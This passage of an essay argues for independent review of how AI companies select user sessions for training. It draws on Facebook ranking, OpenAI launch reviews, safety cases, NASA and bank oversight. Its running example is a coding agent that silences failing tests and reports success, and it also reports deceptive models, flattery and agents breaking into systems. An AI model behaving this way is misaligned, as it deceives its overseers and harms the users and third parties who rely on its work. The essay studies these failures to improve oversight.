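Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches whether users return because it "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". For many products this is reasonable. A programmer who is free to switch tools but opens the same agent every morning is probably getting something from it. Facebook made a similar argument in a statement to CBS News, *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report*, saying that harmful content is bad for business. If that is true, a company that measured retention for long enough would see the harm in its own figures.

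Some harms might never appear in a metric based on return visits, however long the company waited. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused their problems, since unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more. Either way, the metric would count these heavy users as successes.

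Retention also leaves out everyone who isn't a user. If the skipped test in the shipping session hid a real bug, the shop's customers pay the wrong amount for delivery. Those customers don't use the coding agent, so they can't lower its retention by leaving.

### What outsiders can see

People outside the team can often see the results. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook in autumn 2018 that its new ranking rewarded divisive posts, which he had worked out from BuzzFeed's traffic. Researchers can give a released coding agent failing tests and count how many it suppresses instead of fixing the code. If outsiders can find the problem this way, they may not need access to the selection criterion.

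But they would find the silenced tests only after release, and they could not tell whether the selection criterion, another reward or the original model had caused them. Companies may also describe their criteria inaccurately. Facebook told the news site Mashable in 2017 that emoji reactions counted "a little more than likes", but they counted five times as much. Zuckerberg suggested that users could press the angry button to show that they disliked something, although pressing it made Facebook show them more of the same.

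Staff who have access to a system also need the time and a reason to examine it. In 2019 a Facebook data scientist discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit, although staff had had access to the system all along. An average post scored in the hundreds, but a few scored up to a billion, so halving the score of a harmful post could still leave it at the top of the feed.

Facebook has often said that publishing its ranking weights would help people manipulate the feed. That is a fair reason to keep them from the public, but a weak reason to keep them from employees in other departments.

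### Respecting what users want

Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief, called efforts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic", according to people who heard him. OpenAI staff had a similar debate in 2020 about Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to let people create AI companions. Some thought it too risky for vulnerable users, and others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted.

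A user's approval counts for much less if they didn't know what they were approving. Removing the shipping session from the training data doesn't overrule the programmer, who would probably have rejected the changes if the agent had mentioned the skipped test.

Some users can see that an assistant is warm and chatty, and they like it. A reviewer who removes their sessions is overruling them, and should need evidence of harm, not just a personal dislike of chattiness.

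A company that relies on user reactions still has to choose how to count them. Facebook, not its users, decided that an angry reaction was worth five likes. Users also want different things when they react than when they post. People who clicked "angry" wanted to express something, but Facebook's research found that users consistently disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts. A company has to decide which of these preferences to train on, and a growth target gives it a reason to pick whichever produces more activity.

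### Reviewers have targets too

Facebook required its policy, legal, marketing and public-relations departments, as well as engineering managers, to approve every significant integrity change to the ranking. Staff called the process "Eat Your Veggies". Lindsey Shepard, who helped set it up, said it arose from a reasonable worry that overzealous engineers might let their politics influence the platform. Rosen describes it as a way to vet new products for unintended uses.

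In practice it stopped or weakened several attempts to reduce harm. Kaplan said he was trying to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to the process. He and others also worried that some changes would disproportionately affect conservative users while Republicans were accusing the company of bias. Carlos Gomez Uribe, whose team proposed Sparing Sharing, agreed that proposals like his had this effect in the United States, but said the reverse was true in other countries.

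This is a serious problem for the fourth step of the argument. Kaplan's department did not have to increase engagement, so it met the condition as written, yet it protected the existing ranking. The condition should require the person to be free of the growth target and also to have a duty to look for harms that the metric misses.

Alignment staff would meet the stricter condition, but they can also make mistakes. If their managers judge them by how few silenced tests reach the training set, the easiest way to reach zero is to drop every session with a failing test. In the running example, this removes all 24 accepted sessions with silenced tests, but also the 42 honest reports that could have taught the model what to do instead. The next model would probably still silence about 30% of failing tests. Product staff are well placed to object to such a filter, so each group should check the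 other.

Pay matters as well as job titles. Hao reports that Facebook tied performance reviews and salaries to completing projects, so employees learned to drop projects that leaders resisted. An alignment researcher with the same incentive would soon stop raising unwelcome objections.

### A say without a transfer of ownership

Dividing work on a problem among several teams can leave no one responsible for it. Facebook told Hao that no single team handled the effect of ranking on misinformation because the company spread such work across teams. Hao went through a full list of the company's integrity projects and found no team assigned to that problem. Mike Schroepfer, then chief technology officer, had told her earlier that the best practice for important, poorly defined problems was to create a dedicated team.

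An AI company can avoid this by keeping one owner, probably in post-training, who writes the rule for selecting sessions and answers for the results. Someone independent can see the rule and samples of the sessions it keeps and drops, and the owner has to respond to their objections in writing. If the model later turns out to silence tests, the company can check whether anyone raised the problem and what the owner did about it.

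Giving alignment staff the whole decision would only move the conflict of interest, because they would both write the rule and judge whether it worked. They also know less about why users behave as they do. The argument supports giving them a say, most strongly where users cannot see what they are approving. It is much weaker for tone and taste, which users can judge for themselves unless there is evidence of harm.

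## What existing safety reviews check and what they leave out

AI companies already review their models before release, and some of these reviews can stop a launch. If one of them also covered the rule for choosing which user sessions to train on, a company could give someone independent a say in that rule without creating a new process. But most published reviews assess a finished model, or whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe. The main exception is a set of guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026, which covers some of the data and scoring used in training.

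### OpenAI's checks before a launch

In the account it published after the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI explains how much power each check had over a launch in May 2025.

| Check | What it looked at | Power over the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat and personality, as a proxy for usefulness | No blocking power described |
| Hand testing by experts | How the model feels in use | Advisory: OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts |
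| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Could block |
| Tests for hallucination (invented facts) and deception | Misbehaviour by the model itself | Mostly tracked progress |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage | No blocking power described, but good results decided the GPT-4o launch |

The blocking tests probably would not have covered the shipping session, because the programmer had no bad intentions. A deception test might have measured how often the agent falsely reports success, but a bad score would not normally have stopped the launch.

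The launch checks also came late, after OpenAI had tested many small adjustments to training separately and combined them into one model. A new rule for choosing sessions would have been one of those adjustments, so the checks could detect a bad rule only through its effects on the combined model. OpenAI does not describe who approved an adjustment or what evidence approval required.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour for every launch. It would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and said it might let volunteers try some models early. These promises all concerned launches. OpenAI believed that a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed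 to the problem, but it did not promise anyone a say over the next such reward.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which is the best evidence that the company kept its promise. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. The blogger thezvi quotes the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

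Deception was on OpenAI's list of blocking concerns, and the failure in the shipping session was also a false report about the work. But this was an easier case than GPT-4o, because GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on alignment tests and OpenAI had numbers to justify its decision. The harder part of the promise was to block a model when experienced testers think something is off, even if users like it. Jain doesn't mention how users reacted to the model, and a single cancelled launch can't show whether OpenAI approved behaviour at every launch since May 2025.

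According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company also paused some staff's access to a model trained for long tasks after it behaved badly in ways that the pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI built new tests from these failures and then restored limited use.

By November 2026, OpenAI required one safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before its public release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. These reviews can identify a bad model before any customer uses it.

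Safety reviewers can't easily identify the rule that made a model behave badly. OpenAI hopes to do more reinforcement learning on the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra. If one of the rewards taught the model to misreport its work, somebody has to find that reward and change it before the next run. Otherwise the next run will produce the same fault.

### Frameworks for catastrophic risk

The largest developers also publish frameworks for preventing catastrophes, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared three company policies in an early edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that all three set conditions for halting development or deployment when safeguards were too weak for the risks. The companies typically planned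 to test capabilities during training and both before and after deployment, and they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. Companies have since revised their policies, so the comparison shows the general design but not the current terms at Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, though OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of severe harm, including an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It groups these risks into cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

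A review starts before OpenAI deploys a covered model. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think the risks have materially changed. For models under EU law, it reconsiders its published risk report if, for example, further post-training materially changes what the model can do.

These triggers would probably miss a change to the selection criterion. In the running example, ten rounds of selection raise the share of silenced tests from 30% to 88%, but the agent could already silence a test before the first round, so its capabilities have not changed. OpenAI does include deception under loss of control, but one of its examples, a model that can insert subtle flaws that survive expert review, also describes an ability.

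Training on user reactions can also teach a model to manipulate people, as Williams and colleagues found with simulated users. OpenAI's examples of harmful manipulation are mainly influence operations and election interference. The company calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Harmful manipulation is the category closest to flattery, and it therefore has the least developed pre-launch testing of the four.

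Training data appears in OpenAI's framework only as something to protect from theft or disclosure, along with model weights and customer data. The framework does not list the choice of training examples or the design of rewards among the things OpenAI reviews.

The section on allocating responsibility does not fill this gap. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the California law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Irish company's board oversees the risks for EU purposes. OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who governs deployment. The document, which OpenAI uses as its public summary under the EU Code, does not identify which team is responsible for a reward used in training.

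OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the remaining risk of a launch is acceptable. In 2025 OpenAI told Obsolete that it had consolidated all safety governance under this group, whose leaders serve one-year terms (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). The board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the model meets safety criteria, according to Tweakers (*OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*).

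It is harder to tell who does the underlying work. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had handed areas such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding its Preparedness team and said the research leaders for these areas all report to Jain, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). If outsiders can't tell who handles catastrophic risk, even though OpenAI publishes frameworks on it, they have little chance of learning who approved a filter on chat logs.

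### A rule about what a reward may use

AI companies have at least one rule that applies to rewards across all their training. It concerns the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which researchers read for signs that the model intends to cheat. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's recommendation against putting strong training pressure on this reasoning, which was based on the worry that models would learn to hide their intentions. More recently, OpenAI has described an "ongoing commitment" not to apply such pressure directly.

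The rule limits what teams may put into a reward, whatever product they work on. OpenAI and Anthropic both broke it by accident.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes at least three incidents involving the chain of thought (CoT), a model's written reasoning. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems to have been unclear internally about whether it wanted to avoid grading the reasoning. A technical error then exposed the reasoning to grading in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. A separate error exposed it in about 8% of episodes for Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and went unnoticed for a long time.

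Redwood gave Anthropic credit for reporting the errors but criticised its process, arguing that the first technical error should have led to changes that prevented the next. In what it labelled wild speculation, Redwood suggested that many groups may have been building training tasks in parallel, that any of them could make the mistake, and that nobody was directly responsible for checking them all.

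In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built a system to detect such errors automatically, scanned its past training runs and found that it had made the same mistake, which it disclosed in May 2026. Some graders, the models that score responses during training, had been able to see the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored at most about 1.5% of training attempts.

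Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's argument that accidentally grading its models' reasoning during training was unlikely to have made that reasoning much less informative. Redwood mostly agreed, and estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The reviewer struggled to judge the first draft OpenAI shared because it lacked crucial information. OpenAI then added answers to the most important questions, but it kept the scale of its training secret for commercial reasons, and the reviewer considered this the most important missing fact. He also thought the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

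Both companies made these errors despite good intentions, and OpenAI found its own only after someone built a tool to search for them. Redwood estimated that Anthropic could have noticed the larger error in a few person-hours and built a fairly reliable check in a couple of person-weeks. It suggested reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function received. A sample of that size has a 99.98% chance of including at least one affected example if the error rate is 8%, but only a 1% chance if the rate is 0.01%.

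The same calculation shows the limits of random checks on user sessions. Suppose failing tests come up in 1% of a coding agent's accepted sessions, and the agent silenced the test in 36% of those, as in the running example. A reviewer who reads 100 accepted sessions at random has about a 30% chance of seeing at least one silenced test, while a reviewer who reads only ten accepted sessions with a failing test has a 99% chance. The second reviewer has to know what to look for, which is a good reason to involve someone who studies how models cheat.

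A selection criterion is also harder to check than the rule about reasoning. Software can scan every training run to see whether a grader received the reasoning, but no comparable test exists for a criterion that rewards the wrong kind of session, because someone first has to decide what the right kind is.

### The pause in training

In August 2026 OpenAI showed that it could stop training before a model was finished. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and early evidence suggested that the upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. Sam Altman also told the journalist Alex Heath that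 unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", a remark that thezvi quotes.

OpenAI used the pause to secure its research systems and expand its monitoring. Under the new rules, software monitors models during training and alerts safety, security and research teams to likely violations of critical security boundaries. If these teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, and the stricter security has significantly delayed research. OpenAI wrote that many workloads were still waiting to move to safer systems.

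OpenAI was willing to accept large costs and delays to control training. But the alarms on its training runs are designed to detect unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to get around safeguards. An agent that disables a test in a web shop's code does none of these in the usual sense, and a flattering chatbot does none of them at all. The alarms can stop a run in which a model attacks something, but they were not designed to assess what the run rewards.

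### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed a review that does look at what a training run rewards. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation would ideally be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make these arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, and calls safety cases an "aspirational north star".

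The guidelines cover alignment, containment (restricting what a model can reach during training) and monitoring. The alignment part comes closer than anything else in these published processes to covering the selection criterion. It calls for automated and manual review of datasets and for adjustments to graders, so that training does not reward cheating. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Wallstreetcn journalist 卜, AI agents would also look for flawed training tasks and repair them. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, graders should not see the model's reasoning. OpenAI had broken this rule by accident, and it is now part of the review.

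The approval process also includes several features recommended in the previous section. Once the documentation is complete, another team member looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent report. The training team has to respond. A research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. The run's leader answers for the safety case in performance reviews, which might weaken the kind of incentive to drop unwelcome work that Hao reported at Facebook.

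How well this works will depend on who writes the dissent, because a researcher whose manager wants the run to go ahead may write a gentler report than someone from another department. thezvi also thinks three senior leaders are too narrow a group, and would ideally add the board and members of the technical staff so that the power to stop a run is not limited to one level of management.

OpenAI also wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Tracing would also be useful for user sessions. If a company discovers that a released agent has been silencing tests, it needs to know which of that agent's sessions are already in the next training set.

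The Indian Express reports that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. If so, they would cover a rule such as "keep every accepted session" only when the company uses it in reinforcement learning.

| How the company uses the rule | Would the September guidelines cover it? |
|---|---|
| As a reward in a frontier reinforcement learning run | Probably, through the review of datasets and graders |
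| As a filter on examples for supervised fine-tuning | Apparently not |
| As a reward in a smaller update that the company does not class as a frontier run | Apparently not |
| As the measure in an A/B test that decides which version to launch | No, because that is a deployment decision |

The gap for supervised fine-tuning is the hardest to justify. As the algebra earlier showed, filtering sessions and training a model to imitate the rest is a way of rewarding the model. A team could therefore take a reward rule that needs a safety case, use it as a filter instead, and push the model in the same direction without a safety case. This could happen unintentionally, since engineers often choose fine-tuning because it is simpler and more stable. The wider literature does not exclude fine-tuning from safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), for example, counts it as part of the development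 that a safety case can cover.

Even when the guidelines apply, reviewers have to recognise the problem. They would probably object to silenced tests, because skipping a test to look successful is a textbook case of reward hacking, but they might accept a reward for thumbs-up ratings. Those ratings look like an ordinary measure of quality, though users can also give them for other reasons.

OpenAI said in September that it was already putting the guidelines into practice, and by November it listed safety cases among its new processes. It has less experience with them than with launch checks, and it expects to keep changing them.

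### Assessors from outside

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and five other technology companies signed in September 2026, could bring in outside reviewers. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI says it agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Such assessments would cover the criterion for selecting user sessions to train on only if a company counted it as a safety control.

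In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, who can receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including training data and source code. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months to test four claims. The first is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. For this it gets relevant training data, records of changes made during training, and access to researchers, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

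Apollo will examine what training rewards, but it is looking for subversion. A chatbot that flatters people because OpenAI rewarded flattery is not subverting anyone, so it could pass. Another assessor, Transluce, may be better placed to notice this problem, because its job is to find gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after post-training. METR will concentrate on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training.

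Altman had promised outside assessors "employee-like access", but some researchers think the access they have falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Assessors can also ask to speak to staff OpenAI has not approved in advance.

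Access to Slack would have mattered in the GPT-4o case, because employees say the Model Behavior team discussed sycophancy there. An assessor working under Apollo's terms would have had to hear about those discussions from an employee. The assessor could have published the employee's account only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or the assessor established it independently.

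## Review, sign-off and veto as different powers

OpenAI's outside assessors can examine a training run and publish what they find. Under the company's September guidelines, its head of safety can stop a run. People call both powers oversight, but only the power to stop a run would keep a bad reward out of a model if the training team disagreed. A company that wants someone independent to have a say over its selection criterion has to decide what happens if that person refuses to approve it or doesn't answer.

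### Five powers and their defaults

Companies use words like "review" and "approval" loosely. The definitions below are ordered from the weakest power to the strongest. The owner is the person who writes the selection criterion and is responsible for it.

| Power | What the holder can do | If the holder is silent | Who can override | What an override leaves on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Learn about the change | The change goes ahead | Nobody needs to | Only the original notice |
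| Review | Examine the proposal and comment before it takes effect | The change goes ahead when the comment period ends | The owner, by answering the comment | The comment and the written answer |
| Sign-off | Approve the change or withhold approval | The change waits | A named manager who can waive the step | The waiver, its reasons and its expiry date |
| Veto | Stop a change that others want to make | The change goes ahead | Only someone senior to both sides | The objection, the decision and the name of whoever made it |
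| Authority to stop a run | Halt training that has already started | The run continues | The same senior person, by ordering a restart | The evidence for the halt and the reasons for restarting |

Suppose the engineer in the running example proposes the rule "keep every accepted session", and the alignment researcher who should look at it is ill that week. The company has to wait only if the researcher's sign-off is required. Training starts on schedule if the researcher just has a right to be informed or to review, and also if the researcher has a veto, because a veto has no effect until somebody uses it.

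A sign-off protects better against inattention than a veto does. The veto still ranks higher because its holder can stop a proposal that meets every condition the company set in advance. An approver usually judges only whether a proposal meets those conditions, so after a refusal the engineer can fix the proposal and resubmit it, or ask a manager to waive the sign-off. A company can get the benefits of both by requiring a sign-off that nobody below the chief executive can waive.

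The authority to stop a run matters because some evidence appears only during training. If the share of silenced tests rises from one saved copy of the model to the next, an approval given a month earlier is out of date. If no one says anything, the run normally continues, but a company can reverse that default, as OpenAI did for its security alarms.

An override is sometimes right, since the person objecting may be wrong, and the record lets the company find out later. Two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, recommended a similar practice in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). When bank staff overrule a model's output, the bank should note why and track how those decisions turn out. If staff overrule the model often, or keep improving on it, the model probably needs revision. An AI company could track overruled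 objections in the same way. If most of the objections about flattery that its executives overruled later proved correct, the executives should overrule fewer of them.

Records do little if nobody reads them. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the Shuttle programme listed 4,222 hazards that could destroy the vehicle and its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. It had left more than 36% of those waivers unreviewed for ten years.

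### What a veto holder needs

A piece of insulating foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers worried about the damage, and NASA had safety staff whose job was to act on such worries. In its first briefings to investigators, NASA said its culture allowed any employee to stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this was not how NASA worked in practice.

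A veto holder first needs early notice. Once a company has paid for a long training run, refusing the result means wasting that money, and few people will do that over a doubt. The Aerospace Corporation, which independently verifies US Air Force launches, starts its checks while engineers are still setting design requirements and continues them through the countdown. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board credits the corporation's involvement with reducing errors, and gives a failure rate of 2.9% for the launches it covered, against 14.6% in the commercial sector. The two groups of launches may have used different rockets and payloads, so the checks probably don't explain the whole gap.

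Whoever holds one of these powers also needs access to sessions and code. NASA managers refused engineers' request for pictures of the space shuttle Columbia's wing, then expected them to prove that the damage was dangerous, which they could not do without the pictures. An alignment researcher who sees only a summary of a selection criterion is in the same position. The summary might show an acceptance rate of 80%, which looks like success, but the researcher would have to read the sessions to find a skipped test.

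Access is of little use without technical skill. NASA's safety staff could not do their own detailed analyses, so they had to approve the programme's work or argue in meetings where the other side almost always knew more. Whoever holds power over a selection criterion has to be able to read training code and know the product well enough to see why users react as they do.

The time given to reviewers' findings also matters. The engineers' first briefing on the foam strike took 40 minutes even after heavy cuts, but it reached the managers running the mission as a three-minute item.

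People who object also need protection from retaliation. During the flight, some engineers simulated landings with blown tyres "after hours", which the investigators took as a sign that the engineers were reluctant to raise the matter officially. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) summarises the agency's later rules, which let staff escalate a disagreement "without retribution or suppression". Such a promise is hard to enforce when a manager can punish someone through next year's projects and bonuses.

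For that reason the holder also needs a reporting line outside the team under review. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, one division chief represented the centre, the Shuttle programme and headquarters on safety, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. The programme also bought safety services from the centres, so it paid the people who were checking it. An alignment researcher paid from the product group's budget would have the same problem. OpenAI's Model Behavior team has it to a lesser extent. Its doubts about GPT-4o went unheeded, and it now reports to the head of post-training.

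### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. A lending department looks better when its model makes loans seem safe, so it has a conflict of interest similar to a growth team's. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC asked banks for "effective challenge", which they defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. They said effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

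The guidance said that validators, who check whether a model works, should have no part in building or using it and no stake in the result. They had authority to challenge developers and take problems to senior staff. If they found serious faults, the bank was to forbid or tightly restrict the model until they were fixed, and to reject it if they couldn't be. Risk-control staff could restrict a model's use or let a business use it temporarily before validation was complete, subject to deadlines and limits.

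The regulators also explained why a model's users are not enough of a check on it. They rarely challenge a result that benefits them, and they concentrate on whatever affects their own performance figures or pay. Facebook's engineers similarly investigated falls in engagement more closely than rises.

The 2011 text is no longer in force. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other regulators, replaced it on 17 April 2026. It keeps effective challenge, including the requirement that challengers have enough standing to get changes made, but it is looser in other ways:

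- It sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for doing so. Supervisors can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices.
- A bank may use a model before validation if it has an urgent business need. The guidance suggests limits on use or closer monitoring in such cases, but no deadline for finishing the validation.
- Its section on validation mentions adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a faulty model, but no longer mentions rejecting one.
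- It excludes generative and agentic AI because these are new and changing quickly.

The last point means the guidance would not cover a bank's own chatbot, let alone the data behind it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces a request for information on how banks use AI, so the gap may not be permanent.

Even the stricter version could fail under pressure. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion in 2012 on the "London Whale" trades, made by its Chief Investment Office. The bank's own inquiry reported in January 2013 that this office had pressed the separate model review group to approve a new risk model quickly, and that the reviewers may have been more willing to overlook flaws as a result.

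The comparison with training data is weakest on evidence, because a bank can check a credit model's forecasts against the loans that later go bad, but no later event shows whether a chatty reply was good. A silenced test is easier to judge because anyone can run it. Training also changes the agent and its users' habits, so a criterion validated at the start may no longer be valid after several rounds.

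### The unit that can reject a batch of drugs

US drug regulations give quality control units a much firmer power. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of quality control unit* (2019) requires every manufacturer to have a unit with "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, containers, partly made products, labels and finished drugs. The unit can also review production records to check that staff have fully investigated any errors. The government's online edition, the eCFR, still gave the unit authority to approve or reject in August 2026.

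A companion rule, the eCFR's *Production record review*, requires the unit to review and approve all production and control records. This is a sign-off, because a batch cannot ship until its records are approved. The rule on the unit's responsibilities does not name anyone who can overrule a rejection. A production manager who ships a rejected batch breaks the law, while an AI executive who overrules an alignment researcher breaks at most a company policy.

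The rule also covers ingredients, so a drug factory's quality control unit can reject a contaminated powder before anyone presses it into tablets. Most reviews at AI companies resemble the factory's final test of the finished product. The equivalent of rejecting an ingredient would be the power to reject a set of user sessions before anyone trains on it.

The unit has less independence than authority. The regulations define it as any person or part of the organisation that the firm designates, so its members work for the company whose drugs they reject. The unit also depends on honest records, because it cannot catch a fault that the records conceal. In 2013 the US Department of Justice announced that the generic drug maker Ranbaxy had pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs and to making false statements to the regulator, including about the dates of tests on how well its drugs kept.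 A log in which the agent reports that "everything passes" can conceal a fault in the same way, and a reviewer who reads only the report will approve it.

The analogy with drug manufacturing is limited because a good session has no specification comparable to a tablet's, which sets a required dose and a permitted level of impurities that a laboratory can measure. Writing such a specification is most of the work. A faulty batch of tablets also doesn't affect the next batch, and the manufacturer can destroy it. But once an AI company trains on bad sessions, the new model produces more of them, and they enter the next log.

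### NASA's independent technical authority

NASA had tried to make its safety staff independent before it lost the shuttle Columbia. After Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created an office, but its head lacked that authority and the safety staff still depended on the programmes for money. Congress's auditors reported the funding problem in 1990, and another review found in 1999 that safety staff were not independent enough. In 2002 a task force suggested giving an independent safety function one of "three keys" needed to certify a launch. NASA and its main contractor would have held the other two.

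The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the third key an imperfect solution. Its model was the US Navy's submarine and reactor programmes, where the people responsible for cost and schedule cannot relax a safety requirement on their own. It recommended an independent authority to control technical requirements and all waivers to them. Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins".

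A technical authority has broader power than a veto holder because it controls the standard that every proposal must meet, rather than responding to each proposal. In an AI company, it might control the requirement that an agent's report of success be true. Post-training staff would still write the selection criterion, but they could not exempt themselves from that requirement, even if a looser rule raised acceptance.

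NASA set up the new authority in its Chief Engineer's office, outside the Shuttle programme's management. SpaceRef reported that the task group that checked NASA's progress before flights resumed concluded that this met the intent of the recommendation. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describe an arrangement in which engineering managers outside the project appraise the authority's staff, whose funding also comes from outside the project. The staff sit on the project's review boards, so they hear about changes early.

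According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, managers must document their decision on a formal objection, give the dissenter a copy and put it in the project's records. A dissenter who disagrees with the decision can appeal level by level, up to the head of the agency.

The separation has been hard to maintain. In 2018 NASA approved a plan to find gaps in the independently funded authority and clarify its roles (*Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan Decision Memo*, 2018), which suggests some of the work was still incomplete 15 years after the accident. Separation also has a limit. NASA appoints and funds technical authorities separately from programmes, but the Associate Administrator oversees both, according to its governance handbook (2023). Every company similarly has someone at the top who oversees both sides, usually the chief executive. At OpenAI, the chief executive also asked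 staff to make better use of user signals.

In February 2026 NASA published its report on Boeing's Starliner, which had lost manoeuvrability in 2024 while carrying two astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA blamed hardware failures, gaps in testing, leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns. Scientific American reported that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, considered the decision-making and leadership more troubling than the hardware. The technical authority was already in place but was not enough to prevent these failures. This does not establish whether its staff missed the problems, stayed silent or lost the argument.

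NASA's experience only partly applies to AI companies. NASA launches a few missions a year against written requirements refined over decades, whereas an AI company may change its training data weekly with hardly any written requirements. Everyone at NASA also agrees that losing a crew is a disaster, but staff at an AI company may disagree about whether a more flattering chatbot is a failure, and a technical authority can't enforce a standard the company has never adopted.

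The Federal Reserve now says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how a bank organises its risk staff. The Columbia investigators, however, thought reviews would not stay rigorous if the programme controlled the reviewers' funding. Their view seems to fit AI companies better, because a bank's reviewers can point to loan losses, while an alignment researcher with a contested judgement about tone has less evidence and therefore needs more protection.

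### Internal audit and the three lines

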